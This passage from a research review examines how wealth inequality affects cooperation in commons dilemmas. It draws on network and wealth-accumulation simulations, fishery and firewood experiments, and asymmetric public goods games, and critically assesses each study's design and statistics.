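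They then made agents take into account what most of their neighbours were doing. Suppose a cooperating hub earns far more than its eight neighbours, six of whom defect, and gives equal weight to earnings and conformity. Two-thirds of the nine people in its neighbourhood, including itself, defect. If the hub compares itself with a defector, its earnings give it no reason to switch, but conformity has half the weight, so it switches with a probability of one-third. Since six of the eight neighbours defect, its chance of switching in any round is 25%. If it considered only earnings, the chance would be zero.

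Moderate conformity considerably reduced cooperation on networks with hubs at a multiplier of 3, and cooperation matched its level without conformity only at 5. At multipliers of 3 or more, strong conformity led to full cooperation in about half the runs and complete defection in the other half, almost regardless of the multiplier. But on the ring, conformity helped cooperation at these multipliers because isolated defectors copied the cooperators around them.

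Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that even without conformity, clusters of cooperators who are close to one another in the network can, under some conditions, sustain cooperation better than hubs do, and that unequal connections can hinder cooperation.

### Wealth that accumulates

In a third group of simulations, everyone starts with the same wealth and position, and inequality develops as agents keep what they earn. In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) placed 10,000 agents on a grid. Each agent played a two-person dilemma with four neighbours, then copied whichever neighbour had just earned the most. The poorer player's wealth limited the stakes, so an agent with 100 units and one with 2 played for at most 2.

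Defectors do well at first, and cooperation almost disappears. The cooperators who survive are in the middle of clusters, where they have traded only with other cooperators and grown rich. Defectors, surrounded by other defectors, have little to stake, so a rich cooperator who meets one loses little. The clusters then expand, and cooperators usually take over nearly the whole grid. Much the same happened when agents copied the neighbour with the most accumulated wealth instead of the highest recent income. Cooperators were more likely to take over in large populations, which are more likely to contain a cluster big enough to survive the early spread of defection.

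*Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* extends this model to agents who sometimes copy a less successful neighbour, and analyses a chain of players mathematically. A cooperator pays c to give each neighbour a benefit of 1, and both amounts are multiplied by the wealth of the poorer player in the pair.

The last cooperator in the chain before a row of defectors has one cooperating neighbour and one defecting neighbour. If everyone is equally rich, the cooperating neighbour earns 2(1 − c) and the defecting neighbour earns 1, so the last cooperator is more likely to remain a cooperator only if the cost c is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.6, the cooperating neighbour earns only 0.8. Now let each player be 1.5 times as rich as the next, so that the cooperating neighbour has 2.25 units, the last cooperator 1.5 and the defecting neighbour 1. At the same cost, the cooperating neighbour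 earns 0.4 × (2.25 + 1.5) = 1.5. The defecting neighbour still earns 1, because their own low wealth limits what they can take.

If we account for the possibility that the first defector also switches, cooperation tends to advance once each player near the boundary is more than 1/(2(1 − c)) times as rich as the next, where c is the cost. This ratio is 1.25 at a cost of 0.6 and about 1.56 at 0.68.

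The boundary at first moves into the cooperators' territory. Whenever it stays in one place for a while, the cooperator beside it keeps getting richer and the defector doesn't, so the gap between them widens. A wider gap slows the boundary further, until it stalls and then turns back. Accumulated wealth thus raises the highest cost at which cooperation wins from 0.5 to about 0.695. Above that, the defectors advance too fast for the gap to grow large enough. The limit is higher when agents copy less accurately, because the boundary then moves more slowly and the gap has more time to grow. In short chains, defectors may take over before a large enough gap develops.

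Chadefaux and Helbing warn against reading their result as an argument for more inequality. The effect diminishes as inequality grows, and they think the ability to build on past success is what matters. Their rule about stakes also prevents a rich defector from taking more from a poor cooperator than the cooperator's small wealth allows. A fishery lacks this protection, because a trawler owner who defects can ruin the catch of every rowing boat.

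### Who pays for enforcement

Li and colleagues claim that rich, well-connected agents contribute resources to enforcement in some networks, but they cite no study for this. The network simulations by Santos, Meloni, Manfredi and their colleagues do not include punishment, so they cannot show whether hubs would contribute to it. Manfredi and colleagues' results suggest that hubs may be poor at sustaining a norm if they care about what their neighbours do.

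The irrigation model gives a rough idea of what a subsidy would involve. According to Li and colleagues, cooperating pays if the probability of being caught times the fine exceeds the gain from defecting. When all farms have 3 hectares, a defector gains $161 and the fine is $600, so the probability must be at least 27%. In a village of 100 farmers, one rich farmer could reach that probability by checking 27 others a year. If all 27 defected, punishing them would cost $10,800, at $400 each.

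The whole village gains about $35,600 a year when everyone cooperates instead of defecting. The rich farmer would need about 30% of that gain to recover the cost of punishing within a year, which would make them a large stakeholder of the kind Olson described. In the model, however, everyone gets an equal share of the dry-season water. The cost would fall once the others cooperated, with nobody left to punish, so a patient farmer might accept a smaller share. To test the claim properly, a modeller would have to vary wealth and connections separately and let agents decide whether to pay for punishment.

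In one simulation of a common-pool resource, agents differed in both wealth and social influence. Preliminary results linked equality to longer-lasting collective action, but suggested that social influence and the agents' behavioural traits may matter more than wealth for how well the group does. These results are correlations, so they do not establish that influence caused groups to do better or worse.

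### Why the simulations disagree

| Model | What makes agents unequal | What agents copy | What defecting costs the rich | Effect of inequality on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation village | Farm size | Higher income | The same fine as the poor pay | Usually lowers it |
| Network with hubs | Number of neighbours | Higher income | Most of their income, once neighbours copy them | Raises it, especially with a fixed cost per person |
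| Network with conformity | Number of neighbours | Higher income and the majority | Less, since others copy them less reliably | Removes the advantage of hubs |
| Accumulated wealth | Past earnings | Highest income | The chance to grow richer with others | Raises it |

Agents copy people with higher incomes in both the irrigation village and the network with hubs, yet inequality has opposite effects in the two models, so copying alone does not explain the difference. It also matters whether defection keeps making the rich successful and how much the rich influence what others do next.

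In a model by Stilwell and colleagues, bacteria release a substance their neighbours can use, and those in places with more food evolve to release more of it. Spreading the food unevenly raises average cooperation if places with faster growth contribute more to the next generation. If every place contributes equally, it changes nothing, because average cooperation then depends only on the average amount of food. For example, if 60% cooperate in a rich place and 20% in a poor one, the next generation starts at 40% when both contribute equally, but at 50% when the rich place contributes three-quarters of it. These results assume that extra food increases cooperation at a constant rate. With diminishing returns, uneven food can lower average cooperation. Among people, the equivalent would be that the rich cooperate more and others copy them more often.

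Punishment that doesn't grow with wealth, such as the flat fine in the irrigation village, makes the rich less likely to cooperate. Hubs face no fine, but defectors lose when their neighbours copy them, and a defector with nine neighbours loses far more than one with two. This loss works like a penalty that rises with the hub's advantage, and may explain why hubs don't need explicit punishment to cooperate.

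The rich also have more reason to cooperate if they get more of what cooperation saves, as the larger fisher does in the two-period fishery. In the irrigation village, by contrast, large farmers save the most water but get back only an equal share of it.

But inequality that gives the rich more to lose can leave the poor with less to lose. *Evolution of Public Cooperation in a Risky Society with Heterogeneous Assets* (Liu and Chen, 2018) simulates agents in groups of six, where a project succeeds if at least three members contribute. If it fails, each member may lose their assets as well as the benefit. The rich, who have more to lose, often all contribute, while many of the poor do not. Cooperation rose when the gap between rich and poor narrowed, whether the temptation to defect was high or low.

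This contradicts Kun and Dieckmann less than it seems to, because Liu and Chen narrowed the gap by making the poor richer. In one comparison, the rich always have 2 units, while the poor, 70% of the population, have 0.2, 1 or 1.8. Average wealth therefore rises from 0.74 to 1.86 as the gap narrows, and Liu and Chen also find that larger assets increase cooperation. A fairer comparison would keep total wealth fixed, as Kun and Dieckmann did. Liu and Chen also cite a related model by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which wealth inequality led to more cooperation.

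Simulations with a resource that runs out and regrows are closer to a real commons. In a student thesis, *Resource distribution heterogeneity contributes to positive cooperator assortment*, van der Gun mentions one by Perez and Janssen (2015) in which spreading the resource unevenly across the landscape slightly increased the share of cooperators. In van der Gun's own simulation, clumped resources brought cooperators together somewhat more than evenly spread ones, though hoarding of energy by some agents partly obscured the result. However, both simulations vary where the resource is, and villagers who share a patchy forest can still be equally rich.

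## Laboratory commons games with unequal players

Agents in a simulation follow rules written by the modeller, while people in a laboratory experiment make their own choices and earn money according to the results. The experimenter controls only the situation. To study inequality, an experimenter can give some players more tokens to harvest with, better pay for staying away from the resource, or first access to it, like a farmer at the head of a canal. Some researchers instead recruit people who already differ in wealth and compare how they play.

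Experimenters can assign tokens, pay and access at random, so any difference between equal and unequal groups comes from the inequality or from chance. They can't randomize real wealth, and the richer farmers in a village may also be older, better schooled or less dependent on the forest, any of which could explain how they behave.

### Tokens that should make no difference

In the eight-player game that Ostrom, Gardner and Walker designed, a selfish player puts 8 tokens into the resource whether they hold 10 or 25, because either endowment is enough for that. Milam and Monaco (2026), in *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games*, tested this with 64 students at the University of Puget Sound, in eight fixed groups. Each group played 20 rounds in which every player had 10 tokens, 20 in which every player had 25, and 20 in which four players had 10 and four had 25. The order was random.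 Players knew how many of them had 25 tokens, and after each round they saw what each anonymous player had put in.

| | Average tokens put in | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 8.0 | 64 |
| Everyone has 10 | 7.0 | 56 |
| Everyone has 25 | 8.7 | 69 |
| Four have 10, four have 25 | 5.7 (poor), 11.0 (rich) | 67 |

The poor players could have put in 8 tokens each but put in fewer than 6. With the rich putting in 11 each, a poor player faced 61 tokens from the other seven players, and the best response was 36 minus half of that, or 5.5. A rich player faced about 56 tokens, so their best response was about 8. On average, then, the poor did what a selfish player would do, and the rich harvested more than was in their own interest.

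Overharvesting barely reduced the earnings of the rich, who made 139 points a round compared with 141 at the equilibrium. The poor made 57 instead of 66. Together, the eight players earned about 27% of the largest possible surplus over what their tokens would have earned outside the resource, compared with 40% at the equilibrium.

A dislike of inequality would lead the rich to take less than the poor, so it can't explain these results, but spite could. If each rich player would give up a tenth of a point to lower someone else's earnings by one point, and the poor were selfish, the equilibrium would be 11.1 tokens for the rich and 5.5 for the poor, almost exactly what happened. But the same students put in only 8.7 tokens when everybody had 25, so the spite would have to appear only when others had less. Milam and Monaco suggest that people with more may feel entitled to more or care about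 staying ahead, but they did not design the experiment to test either idea.

The limit of 10 tokens may also matter more than the theory predicts. Players in this game tend to overshoot and then cut back, and someone with 10 tokens can go only 2 above the equilibrium of 8 but 8 below it. These players' average may therefore fall below 8 even if they are aiming for it, which gives the rich a reason to put in more. This doesn't explain why the rich put in more than their own best response.

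The experiment shows who harvests more in an unequal group, but it gives less evidence on whether inequality increases the total harvest. Each unequal group had 140 tokens in total, compared with 80 or 200 in the equal groups, and the unequal groups' harvest fell between those of the two kinds of equal group. The natural comparison would have been an equal group with the same total, eight players with 17.5 tokens each.

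### A lake with a memory

In *Playing nice in the sandbox*, Van Klingeren (2020) used a fishery whose stock carries over from one period to the next, unlike the resource in the eight-player game. The 344 participants, most of them students, played in Oxford and Utrecht in 86 groups of four for 40 periods. The lake holds at most 600 fish. A unit of fishing effort earns 4 when the lake is full and proportionally less as the stock shrinks, while a unit held back always earns 1. The remaining stock grows by 25% each period.

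The stock stays steady if the four players together use 120 units of effort, or 30 each. Someone who thinks only about the current period uses all their effort, because overfishing doesn't reduce anyone's catch until the next period. If all four do this, they use 200 units and the stock falls by a sixth each period. After eight periods, fishing earns less than holding back.

Each player had 50 units per period in equal groups, while in unequal groups two players had 40 and two had 60. Since the group total is the same, the short-sighted prediction is also the same.

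Van Klingeren also created artificial social groups by asking participants whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, then having the two camps compete in a quiz. Even this trivial division affected trust. In a separate game, players could send some of 10 points to another person, who received three times as much and could return part of it. They sent 57% of their points to someone from their own camp and 46% to someone from the other. Some fishing groups had two members from each camp. In the combined treatment, the two players from one camp had 60 units each and the two from the other had 40 each.

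All groups overfished at first, and the stock dropped steeply in the first 10 to 15 periods. After that, groups with unequal endowments and a single camp had the most fish left. According to van Klingeren's regression, they had about 35 more fish than equal groups by period 24 and 20 more at the end. Groups in which wealth and camp coincided had about 45 fewer than equal groups at the end. Dividing groups with equal endowments into camps made little difference.

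Thirty-five fish is 6% of a full lake. Groups in Utrecht kept 89 more fish than groups in Oxford, so whatever differed between the two cities had a larger effect than the endowments did. Both kinds of unequal group followed significantly different trends from the equal groups, but when van Klingeren compared the two kinds with each other, the difference in their trends was not significant (p = 0.21). The evidence that camps turn a helpful inequality into a harmful one is therefore weaker than the average curves suggest.

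Van Klingeren explains the benefit with Olson's argument that those with the most at stake do more for the group. Rich players used 34.8 units on average when everyone belonged to the same camp and 36.4 when the poor players belonged to the other one. If two rich players each use 1.6 units less per period and nothing else changes, the lake has nearly 30% more fish after 40 periods. The statistical test of this gap treats all 3,520 choices as independent, though each person made 40 of them, so it overstates how certain the gap is. The rich used more than the sustainable 30 units in both cases, so they were overfishing a little less rather than conserving on behalf of the poor.

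Groups whose members had been more trusting in the first game kept more fish, but contrary to van Klingeren's expectation, there was no evidence that inequality lowered trust.

### Agreeing on shares

Unequal players who decide to harvest less have several ways to divide what is left, whereas equal players have an obvious one. *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas* (Hackett, Schlager and Walker, 1994) starts from this difficulty. The Indiana experiments had shown that communication helps identical harvesters. Hackett and colleagues gave players different endowments, by lot in some groups and through an auction in others. In a third version, they assigned endowments by lot and gave players incomplete information about the situation. They argue that different endowments create a conflict over shares, which can make self-governance fail. *Heterogeneities, Information and Conflict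 Resolution* (Hackett, Dudley and Walker, 1994) examines unequal production capabilities and past investments as obstacles of the same kind.

In *Inequality and Peer Punishment in a Common-pool Resource Experiment* (De Geest and Kingsley, 2020), four players either have 50 units each, or two have 40 and two have 60. The group earns the most by harvesting 100 units in total, but in equilibrium each player harvests 40. The poorer players have just enough to do this, so their endowments don't limit their harvests. An unequal group that wants to reach 100 could follow at least three rules.

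| | Poor harvest | Rich harvest | Poor earn | Rich earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Equal harvests | 25 | 25 | 102.5 | 122.5 |
| Equal shares of endowment | 20 | 30 | 90 | 135 |
| Equal earnings | 29 | 21 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

All players do better under any of the three rules than at the equilibrium, but poor players do best with equal earnings and rich players with equal shares of endowment. In a group of equal players, all three rules give each player 25 units.

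De Geest and Kingsley ran eight groups in each of four conditions, with equal or unequal endowments and with or without peer punishment. (They report 120 participants, but 32 groups of four would be 128.) Groups played 15 periods. In the punishment conditions, a player could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone else. Players saw what each person had harvested but not who had a larger endowment.

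Without punishment, equal and unequal groups earned about the same, 104 and 106 a period. This fits the prediction that endowments don't matter unless they limit harvests, although everyone harvested less than the predicted 40. With punishment, equal groups earned 81 and unequal groups 101, so inequality made punishment less wasteful. The difference in earnings was significant in the last eight periods but not over the whole game. Punishment reduced harvests in both kinds of group, but players paid so much to punish one another that average earnings didn't rise in either.

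Players in equal groups punished about 39% of the time, compared with 20% in unequal groups. De Geest and Kingsley think the inequality gave unequal groups a natural target. Late in the game with punishment, the poor mostly harvested close to 29 units, the amount consistent with equal earnings. The rich harvested 27, compared with 37 in groups without punishment, but equal earnings would have required them to harvest 21. Average harvests in equal groups also settled near 30, so the poor may have harvested about 29 partly because groups tend to settle near that level anyway. But harvests in unequal groups varied much less when players could punish, which suggests that they shared an idea of what was acceptable.

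Only rich players could harvest more than 40, and these harvests were punished much more heavily. In the simulated irrigation village, by contrast, every defector paid the same fine, which was too small to deter large farmers. Rich players punished about as often as poor ones (21% and 20% of the time) and no more severely. This is evidence against the idea that the rich will pay for enforcement, at least when they are only one and a half times as rich as the poor.

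### Better-paid work

An exit option gives the rich a selfish reason to harvest less. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2002), in *Economic inequality and burden-sharing in the provision of local environmental quality*, studied this in three rural areas of Colombia, where 120 villagers played a game in groups of eight. Most had known one another for much of their lives. In the game, each player divided eight months between collecting firewood and other work. Firewood benefited only the collector, but collecting it eroded the soil and dirtied everyone's water.

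In ten groups, other work paid every player 30 a month. In five groups, it paid two players 60 and the other six 20, so the average was the same. If all players are selfish, the predicted total is 48 months of collecting firewood in both cases. With equal pay, each player spends six months collecting. With unequal pay, the low-wage players spend all eight months in the forest and the high-wage players spend none.

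Groups played at least eight rounds in silence, then at least nine in which they could talk for five minutes before each decision. The table shows averages for the last three rounds analysed in each stage.

| | Selfish prediction (months) | Without talking | With talking | Earnings given up per round, with talking (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wages | 6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 66 |
| Unequal: low wage | 8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 139 |
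| Unequal: high wage | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 18 |
| Unequal: all players | 6 | 3.7 | 2.9 | – |

Unequal groups collected less firewood than equal groups, and both differences were statistically significant. When players could talk, even the low-wage players earned more per round (498 pesos) than players in equal groups (460 pesos).

High-wage players spent the least time in the forest, as Olson's argument suggests. But they had little reason to be there, and after the first rounds they did roughly what was best for themselves. The low-wage players gave up far more, as the last column of the table shows, and talking changed mainly their behaviour. Counting only trips to the forest would therefore wrongly credit the high-wage players with the most cooperation.

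However, the way Cardenas and colleagues measured sacrifice favours this conclusion. A low-wage player's most profitable choice was nearly always the full eight months, so any mistake counted as restraint. A high-wage player's best choice was nearer zero, so many mistakes counted as overharvesting. Mistakes may therefore account for part of the gap between the two groups, though they alone would not explain why the low-wage players held back even more after talking.

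Only five groups were unequal, with ten high-wage players in all. Cardenas and colleagues also regard their game as closer to a public good than to a common-pool resource, because one person's firewood doesn't reduce anyone else's. They advise caution in applying the results to harvesting.

### Wealth from outside the game

The result was the opposite when the inequality was real. *Real Wealth and Experimental Cooperation* (Cardenas, 2000) compared the decisions of ten groups of eight people who used a local commons with their actual wealth and occupations. Once the groups could talk before each round, some cooperated much more than others, and wealthier and more mixed groups tended to cooperate less. Individuals were more willing to cooperate if they were poorer, if their occupation depended on a commons, and if they were socially close to the other seven players. *Wealth inequality and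 overexploitation of the commons* draws on videotapes of experiments in three Colombian villages and data on the players' circumstances. It proposes that distance in wealth limits trust and the willingness to return a favour.

Talking thus helped least where people's lives differed most. It worked well in the firewood game in groups with unequal wages, but players drew those wages by lot and didn't know who else had the high ones. Neighbours know who owns the large farm, and they may doubt that its owner has much to lose if the forest disappears.

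These results are correlations across ten groups. Wealth might reduce cooperation because the rich trust less, because the money at stake matters less to them, or because they have less experience of depending on a commons. The last reason would also explain the effect of occupation.

Milam and Monaco mention two further experiments with rural people. In farming communities in Namibia and South Africa, Hayo and Vollan found less cooperation where wealth was unequally distributed. In a study of water sharing in Tanzania, Lecoutere and colleagues found that high-status men kept larger shares for themselves, high-status women shared more generously, and low-status men and women divided the water equally. If status affects men and women differently, the average effect of inequality in a village may depend on whether men or women control the water.

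### Inequality that harvesting produces

In all these games the players are unequal before they start. Owusu, Kulesz and Merico (2019), in *Extraction Behaviour and Income Inequalities Resulting from a Common Pool Resource Exploitation*, instead gave all players the same opportunities and measured how unequal their catches became. In 12 sessions in Bremen, 126 people recruited through a website for small jobs used tablets to fish a simulated stock for ten minutes. The stock grew logistically, as in the Gordon–Schaefer model, and players could change their effort at any moment. In some sessions they could talk, in some they could see the group's average harvest (which the researchers call monitoring), and in some they could do both.

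| | Gini coefficient of harvests | Average income (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.17 | 9.88 |
| Monitoring only | 0.11 | 11.16 |
| Talking only | 0.25 | 14.62 |
| Talking and monitoring | 0.18 | 14.83 |

Talking raised incomes and made them less equal. Without it, players overfished until little was left, and their catches were small and similar. When players talked, most held back and the stock stayed high, so anyone who fished hard caught a lot. Monitoring lowered the Gini coefficient with or without talking, perhaps because players could tell whether others were keeping their word.

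Inequality here is partly a product of cooperation, as in the simulations where cooperators accumulate wealth. Players in these 12 groups all started with equal wealth, and by the end the more unequal groups tended to have more fish. Someone who saw only the final results might conclude that inequality protects a fishery.

Owusu and colleagues also sorted people into cooperators and non-cooperators based on ten choices about dividing money with a stranger. Non-cooperators fished harder and earned more in every condition. But participants made these choices after the fishing game, so the game may have influenced their answers. The researchers conclude that inequality rises with the proportion of non-cooperators, but the correlation across the 12 sessions is only about 0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

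### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Source of inequality | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Milam and Monaco | 10 or 25 tokens | Rich harvest more, poor less; effect on the total unclear |
| Van Klingeren | 40 or 60 units | Higher stock, but lower when wealth matches social group |
| De Geest and Kingsley | 40 or 60 units | None without punishment; less wasteful punishment |
| Cardenas and colleagues | Outside wage of 20 or 60 | Less firewood collected |
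| Cardenas | Real wealth | Less cooperation when groups can talk |

The size of the gap does not explain the pattern. The Gini coefficient is 0.1 for endowments of 40 and 60, about 0.21 for 10 and 25 tokens, and 0.25 for the Colombian wages. The Colombian wages, the most unequal of the three, were associated with more restraint.

What the extra wealth lets the rich do matters more. Extra tokens let them take more, and in the eight-player game they did. A high wage leaves them with the same eight months as everyone else but makes harvesting the forest less attractive. A study that varied both in the same group would be closer to a real village, where the man with the biggest boat often has the best job prospects on shore too.

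The games also differ in whether overharvesting reduces later catches. A rich player who overharvests in the eight-player game faces the same yield table the next round, and the poor make room by cutting back. In van Klingeren's lake, overfishing lowers the catch for the rest of the game, and the players who fish the most lose the most from it. Similarly, in the two-period fishery, a large enough share of the later catch made conservation worthwhile. But the rich in van Klingeren's combined treatment faced the same incentives and did worse, so incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

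The prediction that endowments matter only when they limit a player's harvest fits group totals fairly well but individual harvests badly. De Geest and Kingsley found nearly the same average harvest in equal and unequal groups without punishment, 33 and 32 units. But rich players in those unequal groups harvested about 5 units more than poor players, and about 5 tokens more in Milam and Monaco's game, although both were predicted to harvest the same amount. People seem to treat a larger endowment as a reason to take more, even when it doesn't change which harvest would earn them the most.

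Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Players in a group influence one another, so each group counts as only one independent observation, and most of these comparisons use between five and ten groups of each kind. Groups of the same kind also differ a great deal. In van Klingeren's experiment, which had about 22 groups per treatment, some groups in every treatment managed the lake well and others managed it badly.

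### An hour together and a lifetime together

Most of the players were strangers who spent an hour or two together and did not have to face one another again. A villager who takes too much water may later need help with the harvest from a neighbour who remembers it. Experimenters remove such consequences to isolate the effect of one rule or one endowment, but these consequences are probably a large part of what keeps a real commons going. Even the Colombian villagers, who had to live with one another afterwards, made their choices in private.

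Endowments in these games also reset each round, so overharvesting doesn't increase a player's later endowment and falling behind doesn't reduce it. The experiments therefore can't show whether inequality grows until the rich control the resource or the poor leave it. This takes years in a fishery and happened within a few hundred steps in some of the simulations.

Laboratory players also have no history that explains who is rich, because a lottery at the start of the session decides it. De Geest and Kingsley note that people might stop accepting equal earnings if the rich had earned their endowments through work. In a village, some families may have bought their land and others may have taken it, so people could see the same distribution as fair in one place and as theft in another.

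In the laboratory, dividing people by invented painting preferences made them less trusting of the other group within minutes. But van Klingeren cites a study by Gehrig, Schlüter and Hammerstein of fishermen in Zanzibar whose villages had a history of conflict. Mixed groups in that study cooperated as much as groups from a single village.

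## Laboratory public goods games with unequal endowments

Fishers who limit their catch give up income and leave more for others, so experiments in which people pay into a shared fund can help explain who holds back in a fishery. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tested 16 versions of such a game with 1,692 students at Beijing Normal University. The students played in pairs in ten versions and in groups of four in the other six.

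Each pair received 48 coins a round, either 24 each or 36 for one player and 12 for the other. They played 20 to 25 rounds, and Wang and colleagues analysed the first 20. After each round, players saw what their partner had given. Everyone then played again with a new partner and in the opposite role.

### Returns that grow with each coin

In half of the versions the returns were linear, so each additional coin in the fund added the same amount. The fund multiplied each contribution by the giver's productivity and divided the result equally. With a productivity of 1.6, a contributed coin returned 0.8 coins to each player, so the giver lost 0.2 coins.

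In some versions, one player had a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3, as if one villager had better tools for clearing the canal. Inequality is aligned when the richer player is also more productive, and misaligned when the richer player is less productive.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, had worked out when full cooperation can last in such a game. Their condition is a version of the grim-trigger condition, in which δ is now the probability that another round follows. A player keeps giving everything only if

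δ × (what the partner's coins bring the player) ≥ (what giving costs the player)

When two equally productive players have 36 and 12 coins, the richer player loses 0.2 coins on each of the 36 contributed, or 7.2 in total, and gets 0.8 coins from each of the partner's 12, or 9.6. So δ must be at least 7.2/9.6 = 0.75. The table applies the condition to the five two-player versions and shows how much the students gave.

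| Endowments | Productivity | Each earns if both give everything | Lowest δ | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 0.25 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 0.75 | Between 55% and 70% |
| 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 38.4 | 0.37 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12, aligned | 1.9 and 1.3 | 42 | 0.23 | About 70% |
| 36 and 12, misaligned | 1.3 and 1.9 | 34.8 | None | About 55% |

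The students gave most in the three versions where the condition is easiest to meet. Under misaligned inequality, the richer player gets 34.8 coins if both players give everything but can keep 36 by giving nothing, so no threat by the partner can make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer player.

Aligned inequality produced the largest surplus (coins earned beyond the original 48). These pairs gave as large a share of their coins as equal pairs did, and more of what they gave came from the player whose coins were worth more. Both players gave all their coins in 43.5% of rounds, compared with 26.1% when they differed only in endowment and 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

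Hauser and colleagues had found the same advantage in an online experiment with 203 pairs. Under aligned inequality, most richer players matched the share their poorer partner gave. Under misaligned inequality, they often matched only the number of coins.

If both players have a productivity of 1.6, no value of δ sustains full cooperation once one of them holds more than 80% of the coins. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation is easiest to sustain when the more productive player holds about 69% of the coins. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024) show that more productive players should always get more, but that a group that wants its cooperation to be resilient should divide endowments less unequally than one that wants the highest total earnings.

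Reciprocity explains much of the giving in the linear game. Both rich and poor players gave more after a round in which their partner had given more. When endowments differed, the richer player gave more coins but a smaller share of their endowment.

### A target to reach

In the other versions, the fund paid each player 20 coins if contributions reached a threshold. Otherwise it paid nothing, and the contributed coins were lost. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at half of what the pair could contribute, with each player's coins multiplied by their productivity. Productivity was either 1 for both players or 3 for one and 1 for the other.

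When both players were equally productive, the pair needed to give 24 coins in total. Two players with 24 coins each can simply give 12 each, but players with 36 and 12 coins must choose among the same rules as the unequal harvesters in De Geest and Kingsley's experiment.

| Rule | Rich give | Poor give | Rich end with | Poor end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
| Equal shares of endowment | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
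| Equal earnings | 24 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The first two rules are Nash equilibria even in a single round, because anyone who gives less makes the fund miss its threshold. Equal earnings is not an equilibrium, because the richer player could keep 36 coins by giving nothing. The richer player prefers equal amounts and the poorer one prefers equal shares, and they cannot discuss it.

Pairs reached the threshold less often and produced a lower surplus in all three versions with unequal endowments than in the equal version, even when the inequality was aligned. These problems were greatest in the first few rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little. Unequal productivity did not have these effects when both players had 24 coins.

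Reciprocity plays little part here. A player who sees the other give more can give less and still reach the threshold, and the students' contributions were either weakly or negatively related to what their partner had just given. In every version, the most common outcome was that each player gave half of their endowment.

Under aligned inequality this wastes coins. The pair could reach the threshold of 60 with 18 coins from the richer player, worth 54, and 6 from the poorer one, worth 6. The richer player could also reach it alone with 20 coins, 4 fewer in total. In a substantial proportion of pairs the richer player did so, despite gaining nothing by paying 20 coins for a reward of 20.

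In groups of four, aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus when returns were linear. When there was a threshold, groups with either kind of inequality again did worse than equal groups, but their success rates stayed low in all 20 rounds instead of only at the start.

Wang and colleagues took three of the five threshold versions for pairs from an earlier experiment of their own, so the comparison of aligned pairs with equal pairs mixes students from two studies. The groups of four matter because they repeat this comparison with new data. The statistical tests treat each pair as independent, although every student belonged to two pairs, so the results are somewhat less certain than the tests indicate.

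### A model of how the players learn

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce these results with a simulation. An agent's strategy specifies how much to give in the first round and how to respond to each amount the partner might have given in the previous round. After two agents play 20 rounds, one of them draws another strategy at random and compares how well it would have done with that strategy to how well it did. The better the alternative, the more likely the agent is to switch. Unlike agents with an imitation rule, these agents never copy anyone, which makes sense when a rich and a poor player face different choices.

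The agents want coins, but they also dislike unequal contributions. If c₁ and c₂ are the contributions and e₁ and e₂ the endowments, an agent's satisfaction in a round is

coins earned − β × |c₁ − c₂| / (larger endowment) − γ × |c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|

The number β measures the dislike of giving different amounts, and γ measures the dislike of giving different shares. The researchers searched for the values that best matched the average surplus in the five two-player versions.

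With linear returns, the best values were β = 0 and γ = 14. If the richer player gives 12 of 36 coins and the poorer one gives all 12, the shares differ by two-thirds, so each agent's satisfaction falls by the equivalent of about 9 coins. A version in which agents cared only about fairness and coins, not reciprocity, could not explain how much the students gave.

With a threshold, the best-fitting values were β = 18 and γ = 94, though many other combinations fitted about as well. At these values the same split would cost each agent about 63 coins, more than the pair receives in a round, so they are a poor measure of how much students value fairness. Using the same β and γ for all ten versions fitted less well and made unequal pairs reach the threshold too often.

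The model also gives rich and poor agents the same β and γ, so it cannot represent a rich player who believes in equal amounts facing a poor one who believes in equal shares. Wang and colleagues suggest that this disagreement makes unequal pairs fail. The simulation supports the role of reciprocity in the linear game better than it supports this explanation of the threshold game.

### How much inequality

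Most experiments compare equal groups with groups at one level of inequality. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025), a working paper from Strasbourg, pools 24 published experiments with linear returns to compare different degrees of inequality. The data cover 7,650 participants in groups of three to five.

Equal groups gave an average of 58.6% of their tokens, and unequal groups gave 45.6%. Poor players gave almost as large a share as members of equal groups, but rich players gave much less. Suchon and Théroude estimated how each group's behaviour changes with the Gini coefficient of the endowments. The last column of the table combines their estimates for a group in which half the players are rich.

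| Gini coefficient | Share given by the poor | Share given by the rich | Share of all tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.13 | 55% | 49% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% | 32% |

The decline among the poor was not statistically significant. The total falls steeply because the rich give a smaller share as they come to hold more of the tokens.

This pattern is hard to explain by a dislike of unequal earnings, which would lead the rich to give a larger share than the poor. Suchon and Théroude suggest that people instead want to give about the same share as the others, but weigh this against the cost. In their model, someone gives

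(share expected of others) − (1 − a) × endowment / 2k

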